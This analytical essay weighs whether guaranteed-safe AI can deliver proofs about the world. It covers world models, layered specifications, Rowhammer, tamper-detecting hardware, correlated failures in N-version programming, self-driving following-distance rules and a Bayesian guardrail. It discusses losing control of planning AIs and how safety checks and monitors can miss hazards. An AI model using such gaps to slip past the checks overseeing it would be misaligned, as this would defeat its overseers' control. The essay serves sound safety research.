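2. Nobody will obtain strong proofs against threats that are hard to model, which include most of the gravest ones. Whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation, for example, depends on who passes it on and to whom.
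3. Data about the starting state of the world will be missing. Even a perfect theory of human biology would have to start from a detailed description of a body, and when researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.
4. AI will not help much with modelling until it is superintelligent, if then. It may become good at finding proofs much sooner, but that was never the main obstacle.
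5. A proof about a deployed machine will be worth little without continual physical inspection, because somebody has to confirm that the machine matches the one in the proof.

Critics illustrate the first limitation with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the design of its landing navigation system with a tool that explores every state a design can reach. They found that the design had no bugs for any "legal" input, where "legal" signals an assumption about the environment. The proof covered the onboard design but not the Martian atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor in the computer.

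About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have raised the success rate from about 50 to at most 60 per cent. A successful proof may therefore cover only a small part of a mission. But the engineers were not trying to prove a bound on the risk of the landing itself, so the example doesn't show that a useful one can't be proved.

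### The inference step by step

The critics' shared reasoning has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof establishes a fact about a model, never about the world.
2. Verified systems have failed because their specifications or models left something out.
3. AI systems that act in the open world are harder to specify and model than those systems were.
4. For the gravest threats, nobody will be able to build a good enough model, or to know that they have built one.
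5. GS AI promises guarantees about the world that leave no room for such errors.
6. Therefore GS AI will not deliver what it promises against the gravest threats.

The critics are right that proofs concern models, and the definition of GS AI already allows for this by making every guarantee relative to a world model. Any engineering calculation has the same limit, so the critics need their other premises to reach a conclusion about GS AI in particular.

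These failures support the critics' conclusion less than they first seem to. Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in unproved code next to the verified part, and engineers could fix most of those without learning anything new about the world. WPA2's reinstalled keys and seL4's timing channels are better evidence, because in those cases people overlooked something important or could not model it. Both cases involve digital technology that people designed and documented, so the risk of an omission is probably greater in biology or politics. But this inference extrapolates from a handful of cases, and nobody knows the failure rate.

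How much harder AI is to model than ordinary verified software depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. But in one of their examples, an AI translates programs from C into Rust. The world model consists of conditions on the programs' inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, which is much the same as the environment of ordinary verified software. Smith made a similar distinction in 1985 between "systematic" domains, such as warehouse stock or the flight paths of arriving aircraft, and domains such as negotiation. The gravest threats mostly arise in domains that are hard to model.

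The premise that nobody will be able to build a good enough model combines two claims, one of which is that nobody has built one so far. Carmakers do not sell self-driving cars with a proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be extremely valuable. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. These facts make a detailed model of the body very unlikely in the next few years, but they don't show that one is impossible. Similarly, the fact that verification in 1985 reached only several hundred lines of code did not set a permanent limit.

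The comparison with cell simulation also assumes that a guarantee needs a complete simulation. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model needs only as much detail as its safety specification requires. For example, chaos makes it impossible to forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next year, but we can still say with great confidence that it will stay below 60 °C.

The other claim is that some things cannot be done at all. Nobody can prove from inside a model that the model omits nothing important. Better computers, more biological data and more capable AI will not change this, because the proof takes the model as given. Nor will they remove the need to check that a physical machine matches its description. The critics also predict that models, data and help from AI will be lacking, but future work could prove those predictions wrong. Even then, somebody would have to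 judge from evidence how well a model fits reality. That evidence can be strong, as it is for many models of processors, so useful guarantees remain possible wherever people can gather it.

### Do advocates promise zero failure?

The critics' remaining premise is that advocates of GS AI expect to guarantee failure rates of 0 per cent for complex AI systems in the physical world. This is a fair reading of some passages in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. They describe their scheme as apparently the only hope for "a guaranteed solution to the control problem", and recommend it to anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". They also hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely as formal systems, and without that claim "never" would apply only inside the model.

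It is not a fair reading of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition accepts a bound on the probability of harm.

Even the weaker promise is useful only if the bound on the probability of failure is very low. A guarantee that a machine has at most a 1 per cent chance of producing a pathogen would not be reassuring. Doubts about the world model limit how low the bound can go. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of failure within the model is at most one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is badly wrong. The overall bound is then about one in a thousand, and improving the proof would hardly change it.

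In 1988, Fetzer attacked an absolute guarantee, and supporters of verification replied that they had never offered one. The zero-failure charge repeats this pattern. Against Dalrymple and colleagues, critics instead need the premise that nobody can gather enough evidence to make the doubt about the world model small. That may well be true for many of the gravest threats, but critics have to argue it for each threat separately.

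### Every method relies on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the objection applies to every strategy for making AI safe, because all of them rely on beliefs about the world that could be false. They add that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Smith would have agreed that every strategy relies on such beliefs. He held that people also reason from partial models, and that a person with seconds to decide on a nuclear strike should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer would.

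Explicit assumptions are useful, as seL4's published list shows. But a model makes explicit only what people thought to include, and the models of WPA2 left out the installation of keys. An auditor is much less likely to notice an omission like this than an error in what the model does include.

The reply also leaves out the difference between simulations and trials in actual use. As Smith points out, a simulation tests a program only against a model, whereas a trial in the place of use also tests it against whatever the model omits. Doctors had good evidence of aspirin's effects long before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore go too far if they mean that people can have no good grounds for trusting a system without an accurate world model. Their claim is easier to defend if "ensure" means something close to proof.

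Trials also rely on an assumption, that the future will resemble the past. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, that record may no longer predict much. Trials also do little to guard against a disaster that must not happen even once. Nobody could have tested the missile shield in a real nuclear war. The reply is strong for such threats, because people who reject an explicit model will mostly end up relying on an unwritten one.

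### If an AI can plan, can people model its world?

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that in many of the most worrying scenarios, people lose control of an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If an AI can do this, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to model at all, but it is much weaker evidence that a verifier can have the model it needs. A verifier has to be right about every plan it approves, while a planner needs only one plan that works, so an AI could model a single route to its goal very well and everything else badly.

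An agent can also succeed with a rough model if it corrects itself while acting. Smith describes an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt, using cameras and force sensors to check how well its internal model fits. That feedback isn't yet available when a guarantee is issued before the robot moves. And an AI can do serious harm without planning anything. The warning system at Thule had no plan, but its designers' model was wrong.

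The argument also doesn't show that people could build or audit the model. An accurate model might exist only inside the AI, as billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be an AGI. People would then have to trust one powerful AI to check another, and might get the model only after the danger had arrived. They suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities and requiring safety under all of them. That would keep the model readable, but it gives up the accuracy that their argument from dangerous planning was meant to establish.

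### Designing systems for verification

Advocates of GS AI also point out that engineers can choose to build programs whose behaviour they can prove. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and the same is true of most other questions about what programs do, but engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs. Barwise noted in 1989 that proofs become easier when programmers divide a program into modules and write it with verification in mind. The developers of seL4 and CompCert took this approach and succeeded. For AI, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using formal methods while training a network's components, or replacing networks with conventional software that people can verify.

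Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software where it works but doubts that it can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, developers who insist on verifiable designs will lose to those who don't, and some unverified systems will remain in use. He also doubts that people can stay safe by building only tools that give advice. A user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and passing the answer to a robot.

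Designers also have far more control over the system than over its environment. To prove that a program resists intruders, they mainly need to describe the program and what an intruder can do. But to prove that the program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server, they would need an accurate description of that server, including the bug.

Developers can sometimes make an AI's environment smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. People could describe nearly everything such an agent can affect, provided it has no other way to act on the world. An assistant that talks to millions of people has no such boundary, and redesigning the assistant would not make those people easier to model.

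## Do layered specifications close the gap?

Where designers can't simplify an AI's environment, advocates of GS AI suggest layering the specifications. The term covers three techniques. Engineers can stack proofs, each showing that one level of a system implements the level above. They can have separate teams specify the same goal and require the AI to satisfy every version. Or they can specify the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify one of its parts, such as the network that interprets a car's camera images. Each technique closes some gaps, but all of them can miss a hazard that everybody overlooked.

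### How proofs stack

One level of a system implements the level above if it can do only what the upper level allows. In seL4, the levels are the formal specification, the C code and the machine code. If B(X) stands for the set of behaviours that X allows, the proofs establish

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification)

If the C code does only what the specification allows, and the machine code does only what the C code allows, then any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification also holds for every behaviour of the machine code. Engineers can prove these two links separately, provided both proofs use the same definition of C.

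Components that work side by side fit together through assumptions and guarantees. Suppose S₁ guarantees P₁ under the assumption E₁, and S₂ guarantees P₂ under the assumption E₂. If P₁ implies E₂, the two results combine:

E₁, S₁ ⊨ P₁ and E₂, S₂ ⊨ P₂ give E₁, S₁, S₂ ⊨ P₂

The assumption E₂ no longer appears in the conclusion, because S₁ provably satisfies it. In the sorting program, for example, the helper routine assumes that its list is in order, and its caller guarantees this. Most of the bugs in the three verified distributed systems were at interfaces where nobody had proved that such assumptions held.

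Components that depend on each other need more care. Suppose each of two controllers guarantees that it will not send a bad command unless it has received one. If each command can depend only on earlier ones, neither controller can send the first bad command, so neither ever will send one. But if commands can depend on each other at the same instant, both controllers could send a bad command at once without breaking either guarantee.

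An implementation can also lose some properties of its specification. Suppose a specification allows a program to output either 0 or 1. An implementation that outputs one bit of a password satisfies the specification but leaks a secret. Confidentiality depends on how a program's behaviours compare when the secret changes, so nobody can check it one behaviour at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to include such conditions, called hyperproperties. A stack of specifications needs a separate proof for them.

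Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the stack down to physical devices. They propose "provably compliant" hardware that would check proofs and bind programs to its rules as firmly as the laws of physics. Formal rules they call "provable contracts" would guard devices such as drones. Engineers would start with simple verified sensors, memory and processors and combine them into larger systems, whose proofs would rely on the proofs of the parts.

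A stack with more layers also has more places where an unproved assumption can be wrong. If ten such assumptions each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 1 per cent. Proving an assumption removes its contribution to this risk, but the lowest layer always rests on at least one assumption about the physical world.

### Rowhammer and the bottom of the stack

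An attack called Rowhammer shows how that lowest assumption can fail. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Rapidly accessing one row many times can drain enough charge from some cells in neighboring rows to flip their bits before the memory next refreshes them. By accessing its own memory in the right pattern, an attacker's program can therefore change data that it has no permission to write. If a flipped bit is in a table that controls access to memory, the attacker may be able to take over the machine.

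In the usual formal model of a processor, memory changes only when something writes to it. A kernel proof built on that model is still valid, but the model is false for a vulnerable memory chip. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They cite Mutlu and Kim's retrospective on Rowhammer but don't name the systems, so it is hard to tell what the proofs covered.

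Chipmakers could prevent the attack by building memory that behaves as the digital model predicts. Programmers could instead model the disturbance and prove that their software never accesses memory in a dangerous pattern. Either repair would add a level below the old one, and the new proof would depend on a model of how charge leaks. This is progress because engineers can test such a model in a laboratory.

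Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that much of this lower part of the stack did not exist. Their list of challenge problems includes a framework for provably compliant hardware. They argue that engineers can describe any physical device approximately as a computation, but that someone must bound the error and work out what it means for the device's behaviour.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

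Critics of GS AI have pointed out that even a perfect proof of a design doesn't show that the machine in front of someone matches that design. A DNA synthesiser could arrive with a valid proof and a secret back door in its circuit board. Users of a chatbot are in a worse position because they see only text sent over the internet and can't tell which program produced it.

The proposed answer is tamper-detecting hardware. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key inside the device and publishes a matching public key. A user sends the device a fresh random number, and the device signs it together with a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The user checks the signature with the public key. If somebody opens or alters the device, its sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret key ("zeroisation"), so it can no longer produce valid signatures. Apple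 and Intel already sell chips with protected key storage.

A valid signature is evidence that nobody has altered the device since it received its key, but only if the sensors would have detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. Ideally, they want a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack. Such a proof would need a complete description of possible attacks, and its writers could overlook one, just as the modellers of WPA2 overlooked key installation. An attacker might also learn the key without touching the device, for example by timing its calculations.

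The sensors also don't help if the device was compromised before it left the factory. Researchers have demonstrated a chip with a hidden capacitor that charges a little each time the chip runs a rare instruction, and eventually opens a back door. Such a chip could still sign messages correctly, because nobody had tampered with it after manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also call for protected factories, records of where each chip has been, and designs that are easier to inspect. The equipment in those factories would then need checking too.

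They concede that erasing keys also creates a new weakness. An attacker who can't take control of a machine may still be able to disable it by setting off its sensors. Being disabled is probably acceptable for a DNA synthesiser, but for a power station's controller, a shutdown could be the harm the attacker wanted.

Tamper detection is still useful. A thorough check at the factory and well-tested sensors could replace much of the continual physical inspection that critics expect. For a chatbot, tamper detection could also give a remote user some evidence of which program is running.

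### Human intent at the top

Tegmark and Omohundro put "meta-contracts" above their contracts to control how people create and change the rules. One meta-contract might define a voting procedure, and the highest might encode basic human values. Even with an unbroken chain of proofs from those values to the transistors, people would still have to validate the rules at the top.

The top-level specification can take very different forms. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

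| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | A hand-written formal specification of limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | A formal specification in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification built from parts that AI writes and people audit |
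| 6 | A hand-written formal specification of comprehensive safety properties, which takes substantial effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

These levels are alternatives, not layers of a stack, although one system can combine several.

Chatbot developers mostly work at levels 1 and 2. They train models on people's judgements of which answers are better and write principles in ordinary language for a model to apply. Level 3 is routine in engineering. Designers of automatic controllers prove that a robot avoids collisions with a given probability or that a drone stays within a safe region, and others verify security properties and medical-device software. The higher levels are mainly research goals for general-purpose AI, and nobody has a specification at level 7.

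The scale therefore shows a gap between the specifications engineers can already write and those a general-purpose assistant would need. Running the assistant on a verified stack would not narrow that gap. If the top-level specification were a paragraph of English that a neural network interprets, the proofs below it could show at best that the hardware runs the network correctly.

### Several specifications of the same goal

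If nobody can be sure that one specification is complete, several might cover each other's omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using more than one for this reason. Suppose three teams each write a specification, and the AI may act only if its action satisfies all three. Suppose also that each specification misses a given hazard 5 per cent of the time. If the omissions are independent, all three miss it together with probability

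0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 per cent, about one case in 8,000. A majority vote would be much weaker, because a hazard would get through whenever two specifications missed it, which would happen in about 0.7 per cent of cases. The price of requiring all three is that one badly written specification can block something useful.

The small figure holds only if failures are independent. Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, a method first proposed in 1978, several teams write a program for the same task, the versions run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to hardware, where duplicate parts greatly improve reliability because they wear out independently. But software fails because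 of design faults, and programmers on different teams can make the same mistake.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working independently, wrote 27 versions from the same specification. According to Ganssle, a writer on embedded systems, each version then went through one million automated tests.

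The test of independence compares how often versions fail together with how often they would by chance. For example, if two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independence predicts that both will fail on about one input in a million. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 per cent confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that substantially more inputs than expected caused more than one version to fail.

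Programmers don't have to copy from each other for this to happen. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work independently, the probability that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The independence model leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are tricky, half of all programmers get each of them wrong, and everybody gets the rest right. A single program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. The independence model predicts that two programs fail together on 0.0025 per cent, but the true figure is 0.25 per cent, a hundred times higher.

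Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one programming problem in their experiment. When some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures. Their result shows that nobody can work out the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

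Applying this result to specifications is an inference, because the 27 programmers all worked from the same specification. But the same reasoning probably applies, since some hazards are harder to think of than others. Both definitions of "in order" in the sorting example accepted the empty list, and a second team specifying WPA2 would quite likely have left out key installation too.

The earlier calculation is far too optimistic if the specifications share even a small blind spot. Suppose each of the three still misses the hazard 5 per cent of the time, but in 1 per cent of cases they all miss it for the same reason. The joint failure rate is then slightly above 1 per cent, about 80 times the 0.0125 per cent expected if the failures were independent. Three specifications together still miss the hazard about a fifth as often as one, but adding more with the same blind spot would never bring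 the rate below 1 per cent.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers who could run that test wouldn't need to assume independence, because they would have measured the system's reliability directly.

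Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that N-version programming has become popular again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Versions from a single model may well be less independent than versions from 27 people, since the model's versions all share the same training. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that even among people, minor differences in working conditions would do little to reduce shared faults. Asking one model for ten specifications in ten different styles seems unlikely to do much better.

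Specifications that rely on different knowledge should be less likely to miss the same dangers. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist plot that verified systems could stop at several stages: an AI won't design a virus, a synthesiser won't make its DNA, and drones won't spread it. The design AI and the synthesiser might both miss an unknown kind of pathogen, because both have to recognise what is dangerous. But a drone that won't fly over crowds without permission could still stop the plot, because that rule doesn't depend on any knowledge of biology.

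### Specifying the whole system

Nobody can define exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian, so nobody can prove in general that a vision network recognises pedestrians. But engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues take up a proposal by Seshia and colleagues to write the specification for the whole system, even if some components have none of their own.

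From the requirement for the whole car, engineers can work out what they need from the network. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

If half a second passes between the network's report and the start of braking, the car travels another 10 metres. It will therefore stop in time for a stationary obstacle if the network reports the obstacle from at least 35 metres away. This condition is a contract between the network and the brakes, and it does not involve pixels. Seshia and colleagues have proposed ways to find such contracts automatically, by dividing a system into parts or its operation into stages.

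The contract also separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. If the network mistakes a postbox for a child, the car may brake unnecessarily, but it won't hit anybody. If fog shortens the distance at which the network detects objects, the car can slow down. At 10 metres per second it needs only about 11 metres to stop, so a network that was unsafe at the higher speed may be good enough.

Somebody still has to show that the network meets the contract. This is fairly easy to test in a simulator, which has a record of where every obstacle is. On a real road, the evidence has to come from trials. The braking figure is also an assumption about the environment. On ice, where the car might slow down by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 210 metres to stop instead of 35. A runtime monitor could check for such conditions, but the designers have to know which ones to include.

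For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority. For instance, avoiding a person might rank above staying in the lane. In situations the designers did not model, a backup system would keep to a smaller core of rules, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The smaller set should be easier to satisfy when something unexpected happens, but it protects people only from the dangers its writers included.

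System-level specification works for cars because a collision is easy to define, even though a pedestrian's appearance is not. Harm from a chatbot is hard to define because it depends on facts outside the system. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People would still disagree about some cases because they define "harm" differently.

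## Can a conservative world model absorb what its authors did not foresee?

The braking contract for a self-driving car depended on the deceleration figure in its world model, and ice made that figure wrong. GS AI's main protection against such errors is a conservative world model, which allows every behaviour possible in the real world and usually others too. Modellers don't have to predict which behaviour will occur, but they must avoid ruling out any that could.

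### Proving safety for more than the real world

Let B(X) again stand for the set of behaviours that X allows. Engineers prove that the system is safe in every behaviour in B(model). If

B(world) ⊆ B(model)

then the system is safe in the world too. The two possible kinds of error have very different costs. If the model allows something that never happens, the system may be needlessly cautious, or the proof may fail. If the model excludes something that does happen, the proof may succeed anyway, and nothing in it warns anyone of the gap.

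Dalrymple and colleagues would model people's behaviour as a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. If a probabilistic model assigned a one in 10,000 chance to a pedestrian at the kerb stepping into the road, and the true chance were one in 100, the guarantee would be far too optimistic. A nondeterministic model includes the possibility that she steps out without estimating how likely that is. But the car then has to be able to stop for every pedestrian, including the great majority who stay where they are.

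A model can also use a range of probabilities. Suppose engineers know only that a sensor fails between one and three times in 10,000 uses. The model can include every probability in that range, and the verifier uses whichever gives the worst result. Statisticians call such a set of probability distributions a credal set.

A set can also contain whole theories. If ten models give different predictions about whether a molecule is toxic, the verifier can require safety under all ten. This is more cautious than averaging the predictions. If the risk is zero under nine models and 50 per cent under the tenth, the average is 5 per cent but the worst case is 50 per cent.

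### How far behind should a car stay?

A rule for following distance shows what this caution costs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, considered the worst case on a single lane. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only as hard as its designers are sure it will. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

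d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking rate after that, and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

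Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the reaction time is half a second, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 15 + 0.38 + 124.03 − 56.25 ≈ 83 metres

The rule covers any braking rate up to 8 that the front driver chooses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car never hits the one in front if it starts from a safe gap and brakes as the rule requires whenever the gap becomes too short.

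If the designers doubt that their car can always brake at 4 m/s², they can assume 2 m/s² instead. The gap then grows to about 207 metres, and with cars 5 metres long, a lane carries only about two-fifths as much traffic. At the extreme, they could assume that the front car might stop instantly, which would mean treating every moving car as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the braking figures, since these determine what a driver may reasonably assume about others.

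On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, even the assumption of 2 is false. If the front car still has grip and brakes at 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 455 metres. A car that kept the 83-metre gap would hit the stationary front car at about 27 metres per second, having barely slowed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues foresaw this and suggest separate figures for wet roads, snow and ice. But the car then has to detect the road condition, and the formula has no variable for it. Designers could avoid the variable by assuming a braking rate of 1 all year, but the car would then need 455-metre gaps even on dry summer roads.

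Wider parameters protect against larger values of variables already in the model, but somebody has to think of a variable before anyone can widen its range. The formula assumes that cars never drive backwards, so no choice of a, b, B and ρ covers a front car that rolls back down a hill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to add a second rule for cars moving towards each other. With the same figures, and both cars braking at 4, this rule requires a gap of about 279 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports formal proofs of both rules. The proofs treat the two situations separately and assume that a car must stop and change gear to pass from one to the other. A car that rolls backwards in a forward gear seems to break that assumption too.

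Designers also cannot model other drivers as free to do anything. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that their car will never cause an accident, provided its sensors work and other drivers stay within reasonable limits. Designers can leave people's choices unrestricted in the model when the system can stay safe whatever people do. Otherwise they have to restrict those choices, and somebody may act outside the restrictions.

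### Six levels of world model

How likely a model is to omit something depends partly on where it comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates probabilistic models of cause and effect, which people test against models written by humans |
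| 3 | One or more probabilistic models of cause and effect, perhaps written with the help of AI, which human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the safety specification holds in every possible world |

The test at level 2 checks whether the system gives enough weight to models that people have proposed, for example in the scientific literature. It can reveal that a known theory is missing, but not that the system omits a mechanism nobody has discovered. The experts at level 3 can at least read the model, but they can't detect that kind of omission either.

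At level 4, "sound abstraction" means roughly what "conservative" means here. The simplified model must allow everything that the detailed physics allows. Because physics is unfinished, Dalrymple and colleagues add a requirement to the safety specification that the system stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. Similarly, the car's specification could forbid driving below freezing, so the model would not need to describe ice. The main obstacle at level 4 is the enormous amount of computation needed to build and verify such models.

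Level 5, the most cautious level, considers every conceivable world. Any output would lead to disaster in at least one of them, so almost no statement about outcomes is true in all of them. The statements that are true in all of them are mostly about the system itself, such as that a program's output is sorted.

One system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models of well-understood surroundings, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because the following-distance rule is also hand-written, yet its braking limits come from a judgement about what drivers may expect of each other rather than from physics.

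### Where would the error rate come from?

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues applies to a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A conservative model is wrong when the world does something outside the set of outcomes the model allows, so widening that set lowers ε.

Small error rates add up quickly. With ε at one in a million and a million steps,

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

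so the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent. A system that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the figure at 99 per cent, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But it is also optimistic, because multiplying the factors together assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given that none has occurred before. If we know only that each step, taken by itself, has an error rate of at most ε, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

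People could estimate ε by observing how often the world leaves the set, without knowing why it leaves. If they observed three million steps and the world stayed inside the set every time, they could be 95 per cent confident that ε was below one in a million, provided the steps were independent and later steps were like the observed ones. This seems practical for a braking limit, since engineers can record how hard thousands of cars brake.

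Much smaller rates are impractical to confirm by road testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that society would want self-driving cars to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. A developer would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles to support that figure by road testing alone, and start again after any change to the planning software.

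A simulator doesn't remove the difficulty, because an error rate measured with one program needn't apply to another. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program to within one in a billion. They then install a new program which, once in a hundred million cases, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion at all, even though its predictions for the old program were correct. The problem is worse if the new program is a planner that searches for situations where the simulator is wrong.

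If a conservative model already allows for any response from other drivers within certain limits, a new program can change how they respond without making the model wrong, as long as they stay within those limits. We still need evidence that they will.

### Keeping every theory that might be true

When nobody knows which theory of the world is right, a computer could keep many theories and weigh them by the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the risk of an action under the true theory, without anyone knowing which theory that is. A guardrail would calculate this bound for each action an AI proposed and reject the action if the bound was too high.

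A theory here gives probabilities for everything the system observes, and for harm from each action. Before seeing any data, the system gives each theory a prior probability. As data arrive, it updates these by Bayes' rule, which multiplies a theory's prior by the probability the theory gave to the data and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This gives the theory's posterior probability. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps theory i if

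posterior of i ≥ α × (combined posterior of i and every theory ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The limit on the risk is the highest probability of harm under any theory the guardrail keeps.

Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

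With α at 0.05, the guardrail drops D, because D has only 2 per cent of the total. It keeps C, so the limit is 20 per cent, while the average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 3.5 per cent. With α at 0.01, the guardrail keeps D and the limit rises to 90 per cent.

The theorem guarantees that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk stays within the limit at all times and for all actions. The proof uses the fact that when the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior does not rise on average. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays above α, and the guardrail always keeps the true theory because the combined posterior in the rule is at most 1.

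The result does not require independent observations, which matters because an AI's own actions change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data, in which the guardrail needs only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The resulting limit on the probability of harm is valid once the system has seen enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

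Both results assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. This is the condition B(world) ⊆ B(model) in another form. The set of theories may be infinite, so it can cover much that nobody has thought of individually. But designers must choose α without knowing the true theory's prior. If that prior might be one in a billion, α must be so small that the guardrail will drop very few theories.

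Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small artificial problem. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions whose average rewards depended on ten unknown binary digits, so there were 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a set threshold, the simulated machine dispensing it exploded, which counted as the agent's death and ended the episode. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 of them for each guardrail. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. The agent often died when α was close to 1, where the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average risk.

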